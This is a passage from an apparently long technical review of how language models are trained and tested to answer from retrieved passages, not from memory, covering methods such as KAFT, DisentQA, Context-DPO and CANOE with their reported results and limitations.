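| Empty | (none) | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | A passage about a Hindu epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The question never changes, so the model has to use the passage to work out whether the answer in the third column should be "Ukraine", "Brazil" or "unanswerable".

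Some questions can't have an altered version, because the software can't turn a "yes" into a "no" or rewrite an explanation. The DisentQA training set has 85,540 examples of each of the other types but only 30,653 altered ones, about 11% of the total. The swaps can also produce nonsense, as in one of Ju and colleagues' passages, where a man from Chicago becomes a native of "Amritsar, Illinois".

### The first version of the remedy

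Longpre and colleagues proposed the method in 2021 as a less laborious alternative to collecting better training data. They had found that a model hardly ever answered from memory if all its training passages contained the answer, but finding such passages for a large set of questions takes a lot of human work.

Longpre and colleagues also considered two other solutions. One was a model that can only copy a stretch of the passage, and so can't give a remembered answer that the passage lacks. Its memorization ratio was negligible. But on questions it had answered correctly before the edit, it gave neither the original answer nor the edited one at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on news stories. The other was a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low, since confidence often fell after an edit. They objected that this only replaces wrong answers with no answer.

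The researchers kept their ordinary training set, which paired each question from Natural Questions with one passage found by a search. For each passage in which the software could replace the answer, they added a copy with the answer replaced. The added copies were 25% of the size of the original set.

The table compares T5 models trained with and without these copies. The memorization ratio is measured on altered passages, and accuracy on the original ones.

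| Questions | Memorization ratio | Accuracy on original passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, used in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Natural Questions, new questions with familiar answers | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| Natural Questions, new questions with new answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The ratio fell almost to zero on every set, though it leaves out answers that match neither source.

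Accuracy fell only on the questions used in training. The paper reports this change as −5.0 points, but the two scores it lists differ by 6.0, so at least one of these numbers must be a misprint. The drop makes sense if the model had been getting some of those questions right by repeating what it had memorized. Accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose by 7.1 points for Natural Questions and 4.4 for NewsQA. Longpre and colleagues attribute these gains to the model relying more on the text, especially where memory would have led it to a poor answer.

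That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. On questions with new answers, the memorization ratio was only 1.5% before the new training. The ratio covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it would miss cases where the model had relied on a wrong memory instead of a good passage, and the new training may have fixed some of those. Some of the improvement could also have come from training on 25% more examples.

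### A ranking of sources

A model that has learned to trust its passage has a new weakness, because a search often returns passages that don't answer the question. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, wanted a model that would rank its sources in this order:

relevant passage > memory > irrelevant passage

They define relevance strictly. A passage is relevant only if an answer follows logically from it, so a passage on the right subject may be irrelevant even if it contains the right name. Their method is called knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a particular task.) It has two targets:

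M′(c + q) = a, when the passage entails an answer

M′(c + q) = M(q), when it does not

M is the model before this training, M′ is the model after it, and c + q is the passage followed by the question. The answer a is the one the passage supports, so for an altered passage it is the false answer. M(q) is the original model's closed-book answer. Nobody tells the model which of the two cases applies, so it has to learn to judge relevance from the text.

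When the passage is useless, KAFT trains the model to repeat M(q), the answer it gave without a passage, or "unsure" if it had declined to answer. M(q) may be wrong, and the researchers have the correct answer. But if the model doesn't know that answer, training it to give it anyway would teach it that answers needn't come from the passage, which is the habit that KAFT is meant to break. M(q) differs between models, however, so a developer has to build a new training set for each one.

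Li and colleagues used the language model T5 to invent the false answers. Their prompt described the task as "a game of writing fake answers" and included examples, one of which said the United States fought Somalia in World War I. For a question about where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, the fake answer was Russia, and software then replaced "Hungary" with "Russia" throughout the passage. Some of the irrelevant passages were random, while others were harder because they were on the right subject but lacked the answer.

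### What KAFT achieved

Li and colleagues trained T5 at 3 and 11 billion parameters and PaLM, another Google model, at 8, 62 and 540 billion. They compared KAFT with what they call noisy fine-tuning, in which the target is always the correct answer, whether or not the passage supports it. Fine-tuning on most question-answering datasets implicitly works this way.

They first tested controllability, their term for whether a model follows an altered passage. They used only questions that all five models could answer from memory before the training. One question was which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in, and the altered passage named the Rolling Stones. After noisy fine-tuning, the larger T5 answered "Pink Floyd". After KAFT, it answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)". The note in parentheses appears because KAFT also trains the model to state whether the passage was relevant.

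On this test, the largest PaLM model scored 24 times as high with KAFT as with noisy fine-tuning, and the two versions did about equally well on ordinary passages. Since no score can exceed 100%, the version with noisy fine-tuning must have followed the altered passage at most about 4% of the time.

The other test measures robustness, Li and colleagues' term for how often a model avoids taking its answer from a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The largest PaLM model did six times as well with KAFT as with noisy fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as well as it had before any fine-tuning. But the test doesn't check whether the answer is right. One question is how British art has survived in Normandy, and the passage describes how Norman art has survived in Britain. The noisily trained T5 answered "stonework or metalwork", which is what the passage says about Norman art in Britain. The KAFT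 version answered "In museums (irrelevant context)", which counts as a success although nothing in the passage supports it.

Larger models also tended to ignore altered passages more, especially after ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues stated this as a general finding in the 2022 preprint, but in the published version they wrote only that larger models "may" do so. The largest PaLM model is about 50 times the size of the largest T5 model that Longpre and colleagues tested, so the trend they found seems to have continued well beyond the sizes they studied. KAFT's large gain at 540 billion parameters shows that the right training can largely overcome this tendency.

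Training on altered passages could lead a model to store the falsehoods as facts. Li and colleagues checked for this by asking the trained models the same questions without a passage and counting how often they gave the false answer. At least by this measure, the models learned to use the passage with little effect on what they remembered. The rate of false answers rose from 0.6% before KAFT to 0.7% after it for the largest PaLM model, and from 6.1% to 7.2% for the smaller T5, which had the biggest increase. The rates were above zero before training, presumably because some of the invented answers matched the models' own wrong guesses.

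KAFT is still a standard baseline. Huang and colleagues compared ParamMute with it, although they object that made-up contradictions often don't reflect those that arise in actual use.

### Cleaner training data without altered passages

Altered passages were only part of the reason for KAFT's success. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models without them and varied how carefully they filtered the ordinary training passages. The noise column shows how many of the supposedly relevant TriviaQA passages didn't support the answer, which they estimated by checking a small sample by hand. The last two columns show how often the models followed altered passages in the test.

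| Training, all without altered passages | Noise | PaLM 62B | T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, keeping any passage that contains the answer | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, with stricter filters | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, without TriviaQA | 0% | 52% | 69% |

Cleaner training data raised PaLM's score from 15% to 52%, even though the data contained no false statements. This supports Longpre and colleagues' diagnosis that models learn to ignore passages when the passages in training don't contain the answers. It also suggests that a developer who can't produce good altered passages should at least remove passages that don't contain the answers.

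The last row should be read with some caution because the altered passages in the test were made from TriviaQA. Leaving that dataset out of training removed the noise, but it also meant the model hadn't recently trained on similar questions, and Longpre and colleagues had found that most of what T5 repeats from memory comes from recent training. The improvement from 15% to 33% is better evidence for the effect of noise, because TriviaQA remained in the training set. Every figure comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as the one between 51% and 54%, may be due to chance.

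Li and colleagues say that Longpre and colleagues' 2021 approach makes a model follow relevant passages but leaves it vulnerable to irrelevant ones. However, the version Li and colleagues tested trained the model only on relevant passages, with no altered copies, so their results don't directly compare KAFT with the original approach.

### Two answers to each question

DisentQA, which Neeman and colleagues developed independently at about the same time, trains the model to give two answers in a single output, one from the passage and one from memory, instead of choosing between them. For the altered passage about Brazil, the model should write that the contextual answer is Brazil and the parametric answer is Ukraine. An application could then tell the user that the document and the model's memory conflict.

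The model is always trained to give the correct answer as its remembered answer, on the assumption that it had already learned at least some of these facts. KAFT instead first checks what each model would answer. With no passage, the remembered answer was correct 31% of the time, slightly more often than the answer from a model trained only to answer without text (28%).

Neeman and colleagues trained T5 models to give either one answer or two, using different combinations of the four types of example. They skipped the search step and always used a passage that human annotators had chosen for the question. The table shows the results for the 11-billion-parameter model on 1,365 test questions. The last column is the share of random passages for which the model correctly gave "unanswerable" as its answer from the passage.

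| Training examples | Answers | Original passages | Altered passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | One | 79.34% | 66.81% | – |
| Factual, altered | One | 80.73% | 79.63% | – |
| Factual, empty, random | One | 80.81% | 69.30% | 27.69% |
| All four types | One | 78.32% | 84.98% | 99.34% |
| Factual, empty, random | Two | 80.22% | 64.62% | 35.60% |
| All four types | Two | 78.10% | 84.91% | 99.49% |

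The improvement came from the training examples rather than the output format, since asking for a second answer made almost no difference when the training included all four types of examples. Adding both altered passages and empty and random ones raised accuracy on altered passages from 66.81% to 84.98%, a gain of 18.2 points. Adding only altered passages raised it by 12.8 points, and adding only empty and random ones raised it by 2.5, so the combined gain was about three points more than the sum of the two. Neeman and colleagues trained each version only once, so the extra three points could be chance, but the rise in correct abstentions from 27.69% to 99.34% is far too large to be.

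Accuracy on the original passages fell only slightly. The full two-answer model got 73 questions wrong that the model trained only on factual examples had gotten right, but the overall scores imply that it also got about 56 right that the other model had missed. In 14 of the 73 cases, its answer was correct but worded differently from the expected one, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". In eight, it declined to answer although the passage contained the answer. In 12, it gave an answer that wasn't in the passage, so the training didn't guarantee that the model would answer only from the passage.

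### Why the two kinds of example work together

Abstention training did surprisingly badly alone, given that the model had trained on 85,540 random passages with "unanswerable" as the correct response. Neeman and colleagues examined the two-answer version, which failed on 879 of the 1,365 random passages. Its two answers were identical in every failure. In 176 cases, it had taken its answer from the unrelated passage. They conclude that in many of the others, it had copied the remembered answer into the place meant for the passage's answer. Asked who won the 2018 women's Royal Rumble, a wrestling match, it gave "Naomi" as both answers. Naomi took part in the match but didn't win it, and the passage was about something else.

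The training examples help explain this behavior. Without altered passages, the two answers are the same whenever the passage contains an answer, so training never penalizes the model for copying one answer in place of the other. The table lists four strategies a model might learn and the examples on which each would succeed.

| Strategy | Factual | Altered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer from memory | Yes | No | No |
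| Always copy a likely phrase from the passage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer from memory if the passage is on topic, otherwise decline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer from the passage if it contains an answer, otherwise decline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model trained only on altered passages can still succeed by copying something from every passage, and one trained only on abstention examples can still succeed by using the passage just to check the topic and then answering from memory. Only the last strategy succeeds on all three kinds of examples, so training on all of them encourages a model to learn it.

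This reasoning fits the higher accuracy on altered passages, but it doesn't fully explain the low abstention rate. A model using the third strategy would have declined on random passages without training on altered ones, and the 11-billion-parameter model mostly didn't. Part of the reason may be that Neeman and colleagues tested the saved copy of each model that did best on original passages. For the two-answer model trained without altered passages, copies that did better on original passages tended to do worse on random ones, so this choice favored copies that rarely declined. A smaller T5, with 770 million parameters, correctly declined on 63.81% of random passages when trained without altered examples and 98.61% when trained with them. Altered examples therefore helped at both sizes, but the larger model's gain might have looked smaller if a different copy had been tested.

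The test was also easy. A passage about a Hindu epic obviously can't answer a question about the borders of Belarus, whereas the passages Joren and colleagues studied were on the right subject and lacked only the necessary fact. Neeman and colleagues call their abstention training a proof of concept and suggest using more misleading passages.

### Falling back on memory or declining to answer

All three methods train a model to answer "Brazil" when the passage names Brazil. They differ in what they teach it to do when the passage doesn't contain an answer.

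| Method | Target when the passage lacks the answer |
|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | The correct answer, with no note about its source |
| KAFT | The model's own closed-book answer, with a note that the passage was irrelevant |
| DisentQA | "Unanswerable", with the correct answer given separately as the remembered one |

Longpre and colleagues added altered copies of passages to the training data but kept the retrieved passages that lacked the answer, and the target for those was still the correct answer. Their training therefore discourages the model from overriding a passage with memory but still rewards it for filling gaps from memory. Suppose a passage states only that the United States declared war in April 1917, and the question is which country it fought. A model that had learned its training targets perfectly would answer "Germany" after their training, "Germany (irrelevant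 context)" after KAFT, and "unanswerable" after DisentQA, with "Germany" as its separate answer from memory.

KAFT's fallback is sensible for a general assistant, because a user whose search found nothing useful may still want the model's best answer. A pipeline meant to answer only from the evidence needs DisentQA's abstention instead. An application using KAFT could abstain in the same way by withholding any answer that KAFT marks as given without relevant context.

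A filter based on the model's notes would work only as well as the model judges relevance. Li and colleagues checked the notes of the larger T5 on 1,000 questions, half of them with relevant passages. It recognized 98% of the relevant passages, but only 84% of the passages it marked as relevant actually were. It therefore accepted about 93 of the 500 irrelevant passages, or nearly one in five, and the filter would have treated the model's answers to those questions as coming from the evidence. DisentQA's labels aren't fully reliable either, because its model sometimes labels the remembered answer as the passage's answer, or the reverse.

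## Whether training on altered passages shuts memory out

Training on altered passages changes which answer a model gives when the passage and its memory disagree, but leaves the remembered facts in the weights. A model trained to answer "Brazil" when the passage names Brazil still stores its original answer, Ukraine. Similar training can also make a model favor its memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* presents Knowledgeable-R1, which rewards a model for keeping a correct memory when the passages are wrong. Answering from the evidence alone requires more than following the passage when it conflicts with memory, because the answer must not depend on which facts the weights hold.

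Swapping a name in a passage gives a rough test of whether a model trained on altered passages still relies on memory. The original and altered passages differ only in that name, so a model that answers only from the passage should do about equally well on both. If it does better on one, either the model is still using memory or the swap made the question easier or harder.

### Leaks between DisentQA's two answers

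DisentQA trains a model to give one answer from the passage and another from memory. The two answers should differ when the passage has been altered, but the fully trained model gave the same answer for both on 18.46% of the 1,365 questions.

Aharoni and colleagues give one example of a remembered answer labelled as coming from the passage, and one of the reverse. In the first, the software had replaced Johnny Depp with Ben Savage in a table about *Pirates of the Caribbean*. Asked who starred in the film, the model gave "Johnny Depp" as its answer from the passage. That label would mislead a user, because the model's memory had overridden the passage. In the second, the software had replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis, and the model gave Remak as its answer from memory.

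The answers labeled as memory also changed with the passage. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Passage | All questions | Questions whose answers never appeared in training |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 44.69% | 12.72% |
| Empty | 31.14% | 7.40% |
| Random | 30.18% | 7.10% |

The passage affects these answers, so they don't come from memory alone. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the altered text still contains hints that help the model recall what the edit was meant to contradict. The passage that puts Brazil next to Romania and Belarus still lists Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Moldova and Russia as its other neighbors, which is a strong hint that the country is Ukraine.

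The last column shows that the model learned much of this "memory" during the question-answering training. It seldom recalled a correct answer that hadn't appeared in that training.

### Better results on altered passages than on real ones

The same model answered 84.91% of questions correctly from altered passages and 78.10% from the originals. The model trained only on original passages had done better on the originals, so training on altered passages reversed the difference instead of closing it. When Aharoni and colleagues left out passages that consisted only of tables, the model trained on altered passages scored 96.37% on altered passages and 86.19% on the originals.

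They suggest that the model may detect that the altered text is somewhat unnatural, and regard this as a minor limitation, but it matters more for the claim that the model uses only the evidence. Suppose the model has learned to answer with whichever name doesn't fit. To detect that Brazil is out of place, it has to use stored information about roughly where Brazil is, so it would be relying on memory to find the answer in the passage. It would do very well on altered passages, but might no longer find the answer if its weights held different facts.

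The scoring method probably also explains some of the gap. It requires the expected wording, and an inserted name appears in the passage in exactly that form, whereas a real answer can have several forms. A test on real pages whose facts have changed would help separate the explanations, because nothing in those pages would look edited.

DisentQA's results also cover a narrow set of cases. The training and tests relied on name swaps, hand-picked passages and off-topic passages. Only 35% of the Natural Questions data had both a hand-picked passage and a short answer.

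### Teaching a model to prefer the passage's answer

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) show the model both an answer to imitate and an answer to avoid, whereas DisentQA shows it only answers to imitate. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, had ChatGPT-4 write passages about them, and replaced names in the passages. In one altered passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question is who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen. The faithful response, which the model is trained to imitate, uses the passage to reach Komšić, while the "stubborn" response, which it is trained to avoid, uses the real facts to reach Charles III.

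Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the passage and question, y_w is the faithful response, and y_l is the stubborn one. The probability of a response is π under the model in training and π_ref under the original model. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls when the faithful response becomes more likely relative to the stubborn one, which can happen even if the model still remembers that Charles III is king.

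The table shows results on ConFiQA, the benchmark that Bi and colleagues built from these passages, before and after this training. Questions in the harder set take two to four steps to answer, and the fact needed at each step is altered.

| Model | Follows passage, one fact | Memorization ratio, one fact | Follows passage, harder set | Memorization ratio, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 29.4% → 3.5% | 38.8% → 52.7% | 38.5% → 19.0% |
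| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 55.3% → 15.4% | 21.7% → 48.9% | 60.7% → 28.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 14.1% → 46.7% | 67.9% → 28.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 65.4% → 13.5% | 10.0% → 54.9% | 81.4% → 27.9% |

These are large improvements, but the models still answered from memory in a fifth to a quarter or more of the decided cases in the harder set. They also retained their knowledge. When they were tested on TruthfulQA without any passage, their accuracy at picking the true answer changed by at most about two percentage points. Bi and colleagues count this as an advantage, and for a general assistant it is, but it also means the models can still answer from memory whenever the passage leaves out information.

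The method also worked on altered passages from Natural Questions, where Llama 3's memorization ratio fell from 53.4% to 7.9%, and on prompts that instruct the model to accept a changed fact. But in all of these tests, the prompt conflicts with the model's memory. Bi and colleagues didn't report results on accurate passages or on passages that lack the answer, and they acknowledge that they hadn't extensively validated the method in typical RAG use.

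### Reinforcement learning on made-up tasks

Another team later tested Context-DPO on accurate passages while developing a rival method, CANOE. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, had GPT-4o write 10,000 training questions with passages, based on facts from Wikidata. The questions come in four kinds:

- The passage states the answer.
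- The answer takes up to four steps of reasoning.
- The relevant passage is mixed with others in random order.
- The passage contradicts a well-known fact.

For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a full answer such as "Super Mario originated from Japan", then a short one such as "Japan". The reinforcement learning uses this reward:

reward = R_short + R_long + R_format

Each part is 0 or 1. R_short is 1 if the short answer matches the expected one, and R_format is 1 if the output has the right structure. R_long is 1 if the model can get the right short answer when its own full answer replaces the passage. Without R_long, the trained models tended to copy bits of the passage when they should have written full sentences.

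When the passage is accurate, the model can earn these rewards without reading it. A model that remembers where Super Mario came from can earn R_short from memory, and it can earn R_long even if its full answer is vague. Only the fourth kind of question reliably penalizes answering from memory.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B. Plain fine-tuning used the same 10,000 questions as CANOE.

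| Test | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (altered passages) | 58.2% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 80.9% |
| FiQA (factual version of ConFiQA) | 59.3% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 84.9% |
| FaithEval (multiple choice, altered passages) | 52.0% | 43.0% | 37.5% | 74.6% |
| FollowRAG (retrieved passages) | 44.8% | 21.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |

Context-DPO helped on the kind of conflict it was trained on, made no difference on accurate passages, and hurt performance when the conflict was presented as a multiple-choice question. Its effect may depend heavily on the model and the details of training. When *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) repeated the comparison, Context-DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score on ConFiQA's one-fact questions from 49.0% to 76.7%, with no loss on FaithEval. Qwen3 8B's scores all stayed within 0.3 points of where they were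 before Context-DPO, so the training may hardly have changed the model.

CANOE's results are the best evidence that this kind of training can carry over to new tasks and help models use accurate passages better. The training also preserved the model's closed-book accuracy on the facts behind FaithEval, so here too the model retained its memory of those facts.

Altered passages account for only part of the gain. When Si and colleagues replaced them with factual ones, average accuracy on the short-answer tests fell from 73.1% to 67.8%, still far above the 51.9% before training. About three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on contradicting the model's memory. Li and colleagues had found something similar with KAFT, where much of the improvement came from cleaner ordinary passages.

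Neither the training nor these tests show whether CANOE abstains when it should. All four kinds of training question have an answer in the text, so the training never rewards a model for saying that the answer is missing. FollowRAG's passages sometimes lack the answer, but the scoring gives credit for the expected answer wherever it came from, so a model that supplies it from memory does well. In one published example, the question is what Greeks say when they break plates. The Qwen model without CANOE training replied that the passages didn't specify this. The CANOE version found a sitcom character shouting "Opa!" as he broke plates, and suggested that Greeks might say the same. Most users would prefer the CANOE version's reply.

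### A larger supply of altered passages

Faithfulness-QA, a set of 99,094 altered passages that Ju and colleagues released in 2026, would let developers train on far more examples. Ju and colleagues started with 174,640 questions from TriviaQA and SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia paragraphs. Their software looked for the answer among the names, dates and numbers in each passage and replaced it throughout with another of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953. It rejected 43.3% of the questions, most often because the answer wasn't a name or anything else it could recognize.

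Ju and colleagues left training and evaluation for later, so their work doesn't yet show how well the data trains a model. The dataset has no examples in which the right response is to decline to answer. It does include each original passage, so a developer could mix accurate text with altered text.

Its quality checks are also weaker than their 100% pass rate suggests. They covered 200 SQuAD examples and tested whether the new name was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed and its length was reasonable, but not whether the passage made sense. In one published TriviaQA example, the training answer is "Sri Lanka", but the modified passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. If that isn't a misprint, the example would teach a model to give an answer that the passage contradicts.

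The software split SQuAD's questions at random, and SQuAD has more than four questions per paragraph, so many paragraphs must appear in both the training and test sets. A developer who wanted to test a trained model on new material would need another source.

### Why reliance on the text rises and then falls

Even a model that has learned to follow altered passages may later stop following them. Developers usually train a raw language model on examples of requests and good responses, a step called instruction tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how often models followed false passages during this training. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 30% to 60% early on and then fell to around 35%, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. They found the same rise and fall with two other models and two other sets of training examples.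 Instructing the models to prioritize the text didn't prevent the decline.

Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of training example. If a passage states that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model needs the passage to answer what Emmy played. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may already have the answer in memory. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them teaches it to use the text. Once it does well on those, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples like Einstein's, where using memory as well as the passage makes the right answer more probable.

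Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a very simple transformer with one layer. Its input is a context word c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Leaving out some notation, its score for each possible answer is:

score = σ_c · v(c) + σ_s · v(s) + σ_r · v(r)

Each v is what a word contributes toward an answer, and each σ is the model's attention to that word. Remembered facts are in v(s), the subject's contribution, because "Thailand" alone can suggest "Bangkok". Under the analysis's assumptions, the first training step shifts attention from the subject to the context, and the second shifts it back. Training can also store new facts in v(s), so the model may no longer need the passage to answer an example that once required it.

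Experiments on Llama 2 support this account. Goyal and colleagues removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals, then tested the model on capitals. The fall persisted, so the model wasn't just memorizing the tested facts. It also persisted when they kept only examples with supplied text. But it almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of the examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the text.

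They also found the fall when training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. Longpre and colleagues had found that T5 hardly ever answered from memory after training on passages that always contained the answer. The later model had probably learned far more of the answers before this training than T5 had. Passages that always contain the answer may therefore be enough for a model that knows little, but a model that knows a lot may also need passages with information it hasn't already learned.

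Training on altered passages should help because the model can't answer correctly from memory. If a passage says Einstein played the cello instead of the violin, the model has to use the passage. Goyal and colleagues tested this by adding altered passages equal to 10% of Alpaca, a common instruction-tuning set. The model became much better at following false biographies, which resemble the added examples. It didn't improve when users asked for a familiar saying with a new ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". With a larger instruction set, where altered passages made up only 1%, the model's reliance on the context kept falling during training.

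Adding the altered passages to Alpaca also lowered accuracy on SQuAD's real passages from 76% to 62%. A model that had only learned to read more carefully shouldn't lose 14 points on accurate text. Goyal and colleagues point out that the altered examples discourage answers that agree with known facts. A model may then learn to avoid what it remembers, so its answers would still depend on its memory. DisentQA lost only about one point on real passages, perhaps because its training set had almost three times as many real passages as altered ones. Developers who use this remedy should probably include plenty of accurate passages and test the model again after any later instruction tuning.

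*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction-tuning sets depended on supplied text. The type of conflict may matter too. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), instruction-tuned models from three families rejected brief false statements more often than their base models did, but still followed falsehoods in coherent passages. Training on crude swaps might therefore correct models' resistance to unsupported statements, a resistance that ordinary documents wouldn't trigger.

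### Whether weakening memory makes models read worse

In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for making models follow the text suppress memory too broadly. They think a model needs its own knowledge to compare with the passage, and misreads more without it. They tested two methods, one that changes the prompt and one that adjusts the probabilities of words as the model writes. They counted two kinds of error on altered passages: giving the remembered answer, and taking a wrong answer from the passage.

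| Method | Musique: from memory | Musique: misread | SQuAD: from memory | SQuAD: misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Changed prompt | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Adjusted probabilities | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Averaged over the two methods and two datasets, errors from memory fell by about 6.4 points and misreadings rose by about 6.7. Changing the prompt still reduced total errors, slightly on SQuAD and more on Musique, while adjusting the probabilities increased them on both.

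The increase in misreadings doesn't necessarily mean the models read worse. A model may fall back on memory when a passage is hard to follow. If a method prevents this, the model has to attempt the passage, and some of those attempts will fail. Results on accurate passages are a better test of reading. On those passages, most of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared lost less than five points, though one made the model refuse to answer so often that its accuracy on Musique fell from 84% to 38.3%.

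The critics' evidence also doesn't cover models trained on altered passages. Their only objection to this training is that it is expensive and hard to transfer to other models. A defender of training can point to CANOE, which greatly improved accuracy when passages were correct and left closed-book knowledge intact. ParamMute made models worse at mathematics by switching off layers, which this training doesn't do. The critics have a better argument in the drop from 76% to 62% in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, which shows that a poor mixture of training examples can damage reading.

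The objection is strongest for questions that need both the document and the model's memory. Suppose the question is who leads Bobby Moore's country, and the document states only that he was American. The model has to use that claim and then recall who leads the United States. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025) tested questions that combine a changed premise with stored facts, and found that simple fine-tuning brought only marginal gains.

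Zhang and colleagues' own system explicitly uses the model's memory. The model first writes out what it knows about the question, and the system uses those facts to find the most related parts of the passage. The model answers from these parts, then judges whether it needs more of the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on altered SQuAD passages from 69.5% to 86.3%, and on accurate ones from 95.2% to 96.6%. This is a good result for a system meant to follow the text, but the model's memory now helps determine which parts of the text it uses.

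In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, some of the same researchers later returned to training. They marked the sentences that seemed to conflict with the model's memory and trained the model to pay more attention to them. On ConFiQA's one-fact questions, the trained Llama 3.1 8B exactly matched the passage's answer 91.7% of the time, compared with 65.2% for FaithfulRAG.

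## Other ways to keep memory out of the answer

Besides training a model to prefer the passage, developers can change what the model can write, what it reads, or how it chooses each word. None of these methods blocks every way that information stored in the weights can enter the answer, though some block one way almost completely.

### Copying the answer from the passage

The copy-only model that Longpre and colleagues tested was an extractive reader, which picks start and end points in the passage and returns the words between them. Its memorization ratio was negligible, but after the edits its answers often matched neither the original nor the substitute.

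Longpre and colleagues read 40 of those other answers. In 26 of them, the model had copied an unrelated phrase. In their example, an edited passage gives the number of American farmers as "1000 sq metres" and the number of agricultural workers as 757,900, and the model answers 757,900. Ten were versions of the inserted name, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", so the scoring somewhat overstated the problem. The last four were versions of the original answer. The model can only copy, so those must have been in the text, presumably because the software had replaced a full name but missed a shorter form of it.

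So memory can't supply the words, but it may still influence which ones the model copies, for instance when the selection contains both an outdated name and its replacement.

The training may also have contributed to the low ratio. The extractive model trained only on passages that contained the answer, and T5 also hardly ever answered from memory after such training. This training includes no examples of declining to answer, so the model would probably copy something even from a passage that names no enemy.

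### Replacing names with labels

Researchers can also use software to remove the names that prompt a model to answer from memory. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made about a million fill-in-the-blank questions from the bullet-point summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A program could have filled many of the blanks without the article. In a headline about whether fish oils can help fight prostate X, for example, X is almost certainly "cancer". The researchers therefore replaced the names in each article and question with labels such as "ent212", and shuffled the labels every time a model loaded the example so that it could not learn in training whom a label stood for.

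An evidence pipeline could do the same. Software would replace "Taiwan" in the selection with a label, require the answerer to reply with a label, and then turn that label back into a name. The original and edited sentences about 1917 would look identical to the answerer, so it couldn't reject "Taiwan" as implausible. If the selection named no enemy, the answerer might still write "Germany", but the software would reject that because it isn't a label.

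Replacing names with labels keeps the model from answering directly with a name it remembers, but the model can still recognize what the text is about. In one of Hermann and colleagues' articles, labels hide the names of a man who hosted one of the world's most-watched television shows and the broadcaster that dropped him for attacking a producer. A model trained on news reports could probably identify Jeremy Clarkson. A model could also recognize the war from the date and, if the selection contained several labeled countries, work out which was Germany and choose it.

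Labels also remove information that a reader needs. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) examined 100 of the CNN questions in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. Eight were unanswerable because the software had linked names incorrectly, for instance by giving one organization two different labels. Another 17 were ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer with confidence.

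Better software would reduce the linking errors, but not the loss of information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models predict credit downgrades from financial texts. Anonymizing such texts stops a model from using what it remembers about later events. The models did significantly better with the original texts than with the anonymized ones, and memory of later events didn't explain the difference. Hiding numbers and names removed useful information and changed how the models interpreted the rest. In the example of Ali's train, an answerer that reads only that he traveled from one label to another can't tell which country he was in.

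*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) applies the replacement to the text a model first learns language from, so it learns to read while storing fewer facts. This limits what the weights contain instead of hiding the cues that trigger recall. The model still stores some facts, because the software missed 10–13% of the names and a description can identify somebody without a name.

### Tests with invented facts

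Researchers can rule out memory by testing models on made-up facts. *RepliQA* (2024) asks questions about documents that people wrote about imaginary people, places and events. *PhantomWiki* (2025) generates a new set of fictional people on demand, with articles about them and questions about their families and other details. A model can't have learned these facts in training, so its correct answers must come from the documents or from lucky guesses.

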